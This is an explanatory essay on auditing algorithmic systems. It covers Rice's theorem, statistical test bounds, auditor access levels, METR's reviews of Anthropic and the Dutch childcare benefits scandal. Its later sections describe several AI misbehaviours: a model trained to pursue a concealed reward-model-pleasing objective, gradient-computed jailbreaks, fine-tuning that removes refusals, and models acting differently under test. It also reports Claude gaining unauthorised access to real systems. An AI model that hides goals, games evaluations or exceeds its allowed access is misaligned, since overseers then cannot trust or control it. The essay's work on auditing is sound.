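Kroll and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why inspection is incomplete. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for certain properties, no program can correctly determine in every case whether another program has the property. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program does rather than how it is written.

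The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1937 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

No checker can correctly report, for every scoring program, whether the program ever gives a man and a woman different scores when their applications are otherwise identical. If such a checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any program finishes on a given input, which Turing proved no general method can do. To test a program A, someone would write a scoring program that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then scores the applicant, adding ten points for men. If A finishes, the scoring program favours men. If A runs forever, the scoring program never scores anyone, so it never gives different scores. The checker's report on the scoring program would therefore show whether A finishes.

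The same construction works for every property the theorem covers. (If a program that never finishes has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

Kroll and colleagues infer from this incompleteness that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular program, even if the program's author never thought about the property. For example, if a short program adds up the marks for three questionnaire answers and reads nothing else, an analyst can prove in a minute that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score.

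A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". Many programming languages come with tools that work like this, rejecting any program they can't show to be free of a certain type of error, including some that would have run well. An auditor could similarly refuse to approve a tool unless its maker supplied a proof.

Most scoring models are much simpler than the programs in Rice's proof. A typical trained model performs a fixed number of calculations and stops. It can receive only finitely many different applications, so in principle someone could test it on all of them.

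A weaker version of the inference is sound. Testing a sample of cases never gives certainty about the rest, and a proof is usually far easier to find if the designers planned for one. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can establish particular properties of restricted kinds of program. Rice's theorem applies to designers too, and they work within it by keeping to programs for which they can find a proof. The cryptographic methods discussed later are one example of this approach.

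### How many tests would be enough?

The practical obstacle to testing every possible case is the number of cases. If an application consists of 30 yes/no answers, there are 2^30 possible applications, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that ran a billion tests a second could test them all in just over a second. With 300 yes/no answers, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible applications, and the same computer would need more than 10^73 years. A model that Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud took in 315 variables, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

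An analyst can sometimes understand an algorithm even when it has many inputs. If the call-centre tool adds or subtracts points for each of 300 answers, someone with the list of points can work out the effect of any answer without testing combinations. The number of inputs becomes a problem when the effect of one answer depends on many of the others, as it can in a learned model.

Auditors who can't test every case can test a random sample and, if they find no failures, calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. If the system fails in a share p of real cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 3,000 tests, solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, auditors would see no failures in 3,000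 tests less than one time in twenty.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) starts with a chosen upper bound on the error rate of software that reads financial documents and calculates the number of test cases needed. A tester needs about 2,995 cases without an error to get the bound below 0.1 per cent.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many tests.

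| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in ten million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 10 |

The last column shows how many failures the tests cannot rule out, and the true number could be zero. Running three million tests may be feasible if a computer can recognise a failure, for instance when two identical applications get different scores, but not if a person has to read every application and judge whether the rejection was fair.

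The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tests on three thousand invented applicants based on one template might all miss the same fault. Last year's applicants may differ from this year's, who may have learned which answers score well. The calculation also assumes that the tool stays the same, so if the employer retrains it every month, the old tests give no such guarantee about the new version.

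The number of clean tests needed also depends on who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a tool is safe until someone shows otherwise, 100 clean tests leave that presumption in place, even though they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. If the employer has to show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, 100 clean tests are far too few.

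### Failures too rare for the test

The gap between testing and use is especially wide for chatbots. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Even if the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones, a developer can miss a dangerous answer because it is rare.

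To get more information from each test, the researchers estimated the probability that a query would produce a bad answer, whereas a normal test records only whether the model gave one. This probability can be above zero even for a query the model nearly always refuses. They took the ten test queries with the highest probabilities, measured how quickly the risk rose among them, and extended the trend to a much larger number of queries.

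In one set of experiments, researchers used automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries, they forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest query among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures the developer.

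A developer can sometimes predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing, but the prediction relies on an assumption about how risk rises among the worst queries, which may be wrong for another model or type of harm. The method also requires the test queries to come from the same population as the real ones. The simulated attackers did not adapt their requests to the model's replies, whereas a determined person would.

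### Kroll's reply

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some systems are too complex to inspect. He was lead author on *Accountable Algorithms*, which set out the mathematical limits above, and he still accepts those limits. But he argues that critics who call a system inscrutable focus too much on its internal mechanism. People build systems for a purpose, and whoever decides to use one must believe it is good enough for that purpose. An auditor can ask for the reasons behind that belief and check them.

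Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its calculations. One is to examine its design: what its makers wanted it to do, who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and effects. He calls these intensional and extensional understanding.

In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation may be real, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. A reviewer should reject the model for that reason alone, however it combines clothing with other data. The same approach would work on the call-centre tool. The employer should be able to say what it means by a good applicant, why brokers' data is relevant to that, and how many good applicants it is willing to lose. If it can't,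 Kroll would call using the tool malpractice, and the auditor can report a serious fault without opening the model.

He also argues that complexity is a choice. Aircraft systems are very complex, yet they come with strong safety guarantees. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about machine learning. The organisation making the decisions chooses the algorithm, an explainable model often performs nearly as well as an opaque one, and even the makers of an opaque model can often disclose something useful. There are exceptions, but a company that claims to need an opaque model could at least be required to show how much worse an explainable one performed.

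One weakness of this reply is that a system can achieve its purpose and still do harm. Bekavac and Mayer cite a randomised experiment which found that ranking posts by engagement on X amplified emotional content hostile to other social groups. A recommender designed to increase engagement may be doing what its owner wanted when it promotes such posts. Kroll says that reviewers should question the purpose as well as whether the system achieves it, but to judge the purpose they need an outside standard, such as discrimination law.

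His argument also fits a hiring tool better than a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's developer can't list everything people will use it for. An auditor can more easily assess a particular use of the chatbot, such as screening job applications for an employer.

A rejected applicant may want to know why the tool turned her down, and statistics about its performance don't explain that. *Transparency as design publicity* defends judging an inscrutable algorithm by its overall performance against its design goals, using the philosopher John Rawls's idea that outcomes are just if they result from just institutions. On this view, a rejection is justified if the goals are just, the tool achieves them, and the employer applies it consistently and impartially. Someone who believes that every applicant is owed an individual reason will not accept this. American credit law partly reflects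 that belief, since lenders have to give people they turn down the main reasons.

Kroll claims that any computer system can be made reproducible, but Bekavac and Mayer warn that an auditor of X who gave Grok the same post again might get a different label, even with access to its instructions and weights. However, X's system generates each label once and stores it, so an auditor with access to the stored labels could see which one X had used without recreating it. Keeping such records is a design choice, as Kroll argues, though they would not explain why Grok produced a particular label.

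### Measuring harm without explaining it

Auditors can often show that a system does harm without knowing how. Kroll's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The journalists compared its scores with later arrests, which did not require its formula, and found that the rate of false alarms was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

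Even the explanation that followed did not depend on seeing inside COMPAS. Researchers showed mathematically that if two groups have different arrest rates, and a given score has to mean the same risk of arrest for both, the error rates will generally differ between the groups. People still disagree about whether this makes the tool unfair because they disagree about which kind of equality matters, and being able to read the model perfectly would not settle that question.

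Measuring a difference between groups also takes far fewer cases than ruling out a rare failure. In the earlier example, the call-centre tool passed 72 of 600 white applicants and 28 of 400 Black applicants. If the tool were equally likely to pass applicants from either group, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about one time in a hundred. A thousand applications are enough for strong evidence of a disparity, even if the tool has 300 inputs and nobody understands its rule. They would probably not reveal a fault that affects one applicant in 50,000.

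Knowing the mechanism matters more when someone has to fix the problem. Twitter's own researchers studied seven countries and found that in six of them its algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left. An engineer can't tell from that finding whether to change the choice of posts, the ranking weights or something else. Bekavac and Mayer argue that code can help locate the cause once tests of the outputs have shown an effect. According to the Pulitzer Center, reporters with access to the code, model and training data of Rotterdam's system could both prove discrimination and show how it worked. A regulator that only has to decide whether to suspend a system may not need to know that much.

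### The same limits before launch

Testing a complex system before launch doesn't make it easier to inspect, though some people take the difficulty of inspection as a reason to test earlier. The system has as many possible inputs before launch as after, and 3,000 tests without a failure give the same upper bound on its failure rate either way. A tester before launch also has to predict how the system will be used.

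Amsterdam took more care over this than most organisations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces the history of Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model designed to be explainable and gave it only 15 inputs, which did not include gender or ethnic background. It then ran the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff reinvestigate those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

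In these tests, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the weights of cases in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city listed the bias analysis as one of the advantages of the planned pilot.

From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but was not much better at finding applications that warranted one. In November the city announced it was shelving the project.

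The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. That doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not identify a definite cause. The model was simple enough to read, and the city had tested it on real applications before launch, but the bias appeared only when the city put it to use.

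Amsterdam's early tests were still worthwhile because they caught one bias before the model affected anyone. But preventing harm is an equally good reason to test a simple system early. Complexity makes a system's behaviour hard to predict at any stage, so it is not in itself a reason to test before launch rather than afterwards.

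## What deeper access to a system lets auditors see

A system can look complex because its owner keeps parts of it secret. Several of the dead ends Bekavac and Mayer hit in X's code would disappear if X handed over the missing files. Defenders of audits therefore reply that many systems are opaque only because their owners won't let auditors look inside. The strength of this reply depends on whether auditors with inside access find faults that other auditors miss.

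### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test cases and try by hand to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible answer | Search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures |
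| White-box | Weights, gradients and activations (the numbers a model computes while handling an input), and the ability to train the model further | Calculate inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal workings, and bring out suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests | Trace a fault to its source and judge the developer's decisions |

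White-box and outside-the-box access are different kinds of access, and neither includes the other. An auditor may have a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on, or have all of its documentation without being able to run it.

When the paper appeared, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models relied on queries and a few documents, such as the short summaries developers publish with a model. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result means less if the auditor could only send queries.

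### A gender test that finds nothing

Suppose the call-centre tool has one field for the applicant's gender and another for any employment gap longer than six months. An auditor with black-box access submits 1,000 applications twice, changing only the gender field, and both versions of every application get the same score. The auditor can truthfully report that the field made no difference in any of these cases. Many readers would conclude that the tool treats men and women alike.

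The training data give reason to doubt this. They cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women who used to work for the employer. Of these, 100 men and 400 women had an employment gap, so 80 per cent of the people with a gap were women. Supervisors had given people with gaps lower ratings, and the tool learned to mark such applicants down.

Say the tool passes 15 per cent of applicants without a gap and 5 per cent of those with one. If new applicants resemble the former employees, it will pass 14 per cent of men (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5) and 11 per cent of women (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5). The impact ratio is 11/14, or about 0.79, even though the gender field has no effect on who passes.

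With white-box access, an auditor could use gradients to see which answers affect the score most, without changing each one in turn. The employment gap would be near the top of the list, but the auditor couldn't learn from the weights who has gaps.

The training data show that gaps are more common among women, but they can't show that the tool relies on gaps. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that developers can train very different models on the same data. To establish that the gap stands in for gender, the auditor also needs evidence from the model. Here a few queries that change only the gap field would be enough, without access to the weights.

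Documents and staff interviews can reveal whether anyone knew about the link with gender. An email might show that the developer noticed it but kept the gap field because the field improved the tool's predictions. A supervisor might explain that ratings fell for people who came back from parental leave on shorter hours. Under much of American law, culpability depends partly on intent, as Cen and Alur note, and queries can't reveal it. Staff may forget or mislead, so an auditor should check their accounts against the data.

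### How far queries can go

The gender test missed the disparity because the auditor changed the wrong thing. A better black-box test would run realistic applications from men and women through the tool and compare the pass rates. This would reveal the difference between 14 and 11 per cent, but not its cause.

How many applications this takes depends on the size of the difference and on which errors the auditor is willing to risk. Cen and Alur say the auditor has to consider how often the test would flag a compliant system and how often it would miss a non-compliant one. They don't give one number of queries for every audit, because the number also depends on assumptions about who applies.

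A standard formula gives an approximate answer for the call-centre tool. If n is the number of applicants in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For pass rates of 14 and 11 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,900 men and 1,900 women. For 14 and 13 per cent, it takes about 18,300 of each. A computer can score that many applications quickly, but the auditor may struggle to find enough realistic applicants whose gender is known, especially if employers refuse to share their hiring data.

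Testing for many things at once also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor checks a tool that meets all 20 independent criteria, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have the same effect. They also suggest saving queries by choosing each new one based on the answers so far.

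Cen and Alur partly defend black-box audits because queries test the actual system people will use. An auditor who sees only the training data, the training procedure or the model's structure without its weights is examining something that could produce many different models. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets, can be used before launch, and let an auditor give several products the same test. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and white-box access to being able to inspect every component as well.

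A system may behave differently when someone is testing it, as Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026). The claim that audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice therefore goes too far.

Casper and colleagues list weaknesses beyond the theoretical limits on what any finite set of tests can prove. An auditor who can only send queries can't separate a model from the filters around it. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may have declined or a filter may have blocked the answer, and the difference matters if someone later obtains the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because its explanation often doesn't match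 the process that produced the answer.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and accept that some audits need more. In one of their examples, an audit of the training procedure might have caught a fault in how Facebook ranked posts. Around 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the weighting could at least have asked the company to justify it.

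How much access auditors should get by default is still disputed. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to everything, since an audit that has to work for many products can't be tailored to each one. This is reasonable when the law concerns selection rates, which auditors can measure with queries, but much less convincing when the question is whether a general-purpose model could ever help someone build a weapon.

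### What weights and gradients add

An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to an input will push the model towards failure. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person typing test questions would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, came from this method. Researchers had no access to those models' weights, so they calculated attacks on an openly available model and found that the same attacks worked on the closed ones. An auditor with white-box access can calculate attacks on the target model directly.

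Being able to train a model further helps an auditor tell whether the model lacks an ability or has only been trained not to show it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, and researchers have shown that further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of the protection. An auditor who repeats this can find out what someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to train it, could get it to do.

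Auditors can also look for particular information inside a model. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only compare its answers to users who say they are liberal with its answers to users who say they are conservative. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a simple program to guess a user's politics from them. If no such program succeeds, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

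If the program succeeds, the model contains the information, though it may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have built a poor program. The same method could show whether the call-centre tool has reconstructed applicants' gender from other answers, if the auditor knows the gender of enough applicants to train the program.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best way to test whether access helps auditors is to plant a known fault and see which of them find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), a group led by researchers at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to investigate it without revealing the objective or the training method.

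The objective involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

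The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective, while the fourth team, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret.

This exercise is direct evidence that deeper access helps auditors, but it involved only four teams, whose members may also have differed in skill. Each team had both the weights and the training data or neither, so the result can't show which mattered more. The training data were unusually helpful because they contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, and a real company's data might contain no such clue. The exercise does show that an auditor who can only send queries may miss a serious fault that others find in the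 same model.

### METR at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has examined Anthropic's models with several kinds of access. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly by sending it queries (METR, 2026). METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities, but couldn't establish one because too few tasks were hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A little extra evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly as capable as the existing trend predicted.

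METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and answered questions with unpublished evidence. METR acknowledged that its methods would have failed if the developer had tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public documents to review Anthropic's report on the risk of models automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

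Access to an internal document also mattered in October 2026, when three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

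The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but published it without redactions.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement that gave METR staff access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in the company's offices on its equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic can't veto the team's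 reports but can require narrow redactions.

In November METR published the results of an assessment that used extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so METR's staff remained uncertain even after seeing it.

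METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had much heavier redactions than an earlier pilot. METR noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified.

Preparing for an outside evaluator can itself expose faults. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude, connected to the internet by mistake, gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's staff then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They discovered the set while assembling records that METR had requested. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and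 found no other incidents as serious.

### Are embedded evaluators a real check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

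Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The main weakness of the comparison is that a bank can't send its supervisor away. METR's criticisms show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but not that it could make the company change course or that it could keep its own access after a more damaging report. Accreditation wouldn't solve this, since a highly competent evaluator could still depend on the company's permission.

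Another objection would apply even to a fully independent evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public so that researchers can develop standards. The November redactions strengthen her case because the evidence was ambiguous and other experts who might have interpreted it differently couldn't see it.

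Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, also thinks access alone is not enough. According to EconoTimes, she believes evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### What internal inspection can show

Casper and colleagues hoped that thoroughly understanding a model's internal calculations would provide evidence that certain failures won't happen, which is hard to get by querying the model. They acknowledged that researchers had managed such analysis only for simple tasks.

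Extending that analysis to large models was still an open challenge at the time. Partial tools can still help, though. The successful teams in the hidden-objective exercise used sparse autoencoders without a complete account of how the model worked.

An auditor can therefore use such tools to find leads. If a model's internal activity suggests that its answers are tailored to its grader, the auditor can design queries to test that suspicion and search the training data for the cause of the behavior. If the tools find nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned much less, because the tools may have missed something.

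These limits matter less for a simple points-based scoring model, which an auditor with access can read in full. An auditor with access to a large language model has more ways to look for faults but cannot be sure of finding them all.

### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system. An auditor with enough access could nearly rebuild the system. A thief who copied the weights of a powerful model could remove its safeguards.

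Some companies have used weaker arguments. When Google lobbied over the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about a rule learned from data, but that is a reason to give auditors the model and the data as well.

Most of the security risk comes from letting material leave the company, and auditors can often avoid that. They can work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, or send their tests to the company's computers and receive only the results. Casper and colleagues warn that even results can leak a model, since someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular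 requests. They also point out that companies already trust these secrets to employees whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Protecting trade secrets is therefore a better reason to withhold evidence from the public than from an auditor who is bound to secrecy. But even when the auditor sees everything, readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the auditor's judgment. A company could reduce this reliance on one auditor by letting a second, independent evaluator examine the same evidence.

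Deeper access also raises a privacy problem, because the people in the training data never agreed to an audit. To discover that employment gaps are a proxy for gender, someone has to link real people's gender to their work histories. European data protection law requires any such use of personal data to be necessary and proportionate.

The auditor of the call-centre tool needs only the number of men and women with and without a gap, not the individual records. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which the auditor writes a program and tests it on mock data, and the company then runs it on the real data. Here, the employer would return four totals and no names, though the auditor would still need a way to check that it had used the real records.

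## Do audits come too late?

Even a skilled auditor with full access to the call-centre tool can't give last year's rejected applicants the jobs they missed. Critics of auditing argue that some harms, like this one, cannot be undone. An ex post audit starts only after a system has begun to affect people. Finding a fault takes time and correcting it takes longer, and the harm continues in the meantime. The critics conclude that systems should be checked before deployment. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) partly agree. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, they observe that outsiders tend to audit a system when it has already harmed its users.

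The argument for acting before deployment is stronger when the harm can't be undone. A lender can refund an overcharge with interest, but nobody can give back the years a child spent in foster care. The argument also assumes that an early check would have found the fault and that waiting for the check would have done less harm than the fault did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some parents have to return money. From 2011 the government cracked down on fraud, and the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The office could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature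 or a late payment towards the fees. If parents it had labelled fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the office assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Families fell into debt, lost their homes and broke up.

The tax office used an algorithm called the risk classification model to help choose whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explained how it worked in a July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared each new application with those examples and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1. It used several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the nursery and whether the applicant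 was a Dutch citizen. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | The tax office starts running the model every month |
| April 2017 | An informant tells the data protection authority that the tax office may be using nationality to select people for checks |
| July 2017 | The tax office denies this in writing |
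| 2018 | The wider scandal becomes public |
| October 2018 | The citizenship indicator disappears from the model |
| April 2019 | The head of the benefits department concedes that the denial was partly wrong and partly incomplete |
| November 2019 | The model runs for the last time |
| July 2020 | The authority finds the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax office abandons the model for good |
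| January 2021 | The Dutch cabinet resigns over the scandal |

The model ran 80 times, going by the dates in a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people it had selected, including some applicants for rent benefit, which the model also covered. A disproportionate number were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch citizenship. According to figures published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.39 times those of other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. These ratios don't isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator, because the groups may also have differed in income and other factors the model used.

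When the tax office retrained the model, it dropped the citizenship indicator because the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was unfair.

Compensating the parents has taken even longer. After a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By mid-2026 it had completed nearly all the individual assessments but was still settling claims for additional damage, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims was processing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. The government expects to miss that deadline, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*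 (2026) puts the cost of another year at about €200 million.

Compensation cannot repair some of the harm. The authorities removed some affected parents' children from their homes. In September 2026 the government was still reporting on its support for those young people, in a letter published as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire* (2026). In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a court ruling published in November 2026. The court had ruled, more than 13 years after the model was first run, that the state was liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

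### Would an earlier check have helped?

The scandal is strong evidence that harm can be irreversible and correction very slow. It is weaker evidence that ex post audits have to be slow, because the data protection authority began asking questions only after the tip-off, four years after launch, and then received a misleading answer.

An audit in the first months could have found the disparity. Suppose that 20 per cent of benefit recipients were of foreign descent. With Equinet's ratio for 2014, they would make up about 68 per cent of the people the model selected. An auditor who looked at 100 selected people would find about 68 of foreign descent, when about 20 would be expected if descent made no difference. That gap is far too large to be chance. The auditor would have needed data on descent and the tax office's cooperation, but not years of results.

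Finding problems didn't guarantee that they would be fixed either. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh, but the model ran for two more years. An organisation that ignores warnings about a live system may also ignore warnings before launch, unless someone has the power to stop the launch.

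A check before April 2013 would have had the big advantage of requiring no statistics. The tax office said citizenship had been an indicator since 2013, although surviving records confirm this only from March 2016. Anyone reading the list of indicators could have asked why citizenship was on it. Foreigners' right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator for lawful residence in the versions it examined. Amnesty International found that the tax office had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

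Deleting citizenship from the model would not have removed all information about nationality, because another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, showed how long that person had been in the Netherlands. The Dutch state secretary for finance told parliament that this indicator was linked to nationality only in April 2022, two years after the tax office had abandoned the model.

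Testing the model alone would also not have prevented most of the scandal. Staff made the final decisions, and until the end of 2019 they applied the rules so strictly that a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole benefit. Amnesty International, a severe critic of the model, calls it a small but important part of what happened. A fairer model would have sent a different group of parents into the same harsh procedure. Preventing that would have required someone to examine the policy as well as the software.

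### What a prior test is worth

Suppose a benefits agency's new system wrongly refuses 200 people a month and nobody notices for 15 months, by which time it has wrongly refused 3,000 people. A test before launch that catches 70 per cent of such faults would prevent an average of 0.7 × 3,000 = 2,100 wrongful refusals. In any single case, though, it would prevent all 3,000 if it caught the fault and none if it missed it.

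The result looks different if the agency could also speed up its checks after launch.

| Checks | Average number of wrongful refusals |
|---|---|
| None before launch, fault stopped after 15 months | 3,000 |
| Test before launch, missed faults stopped after 15 months | 900 |
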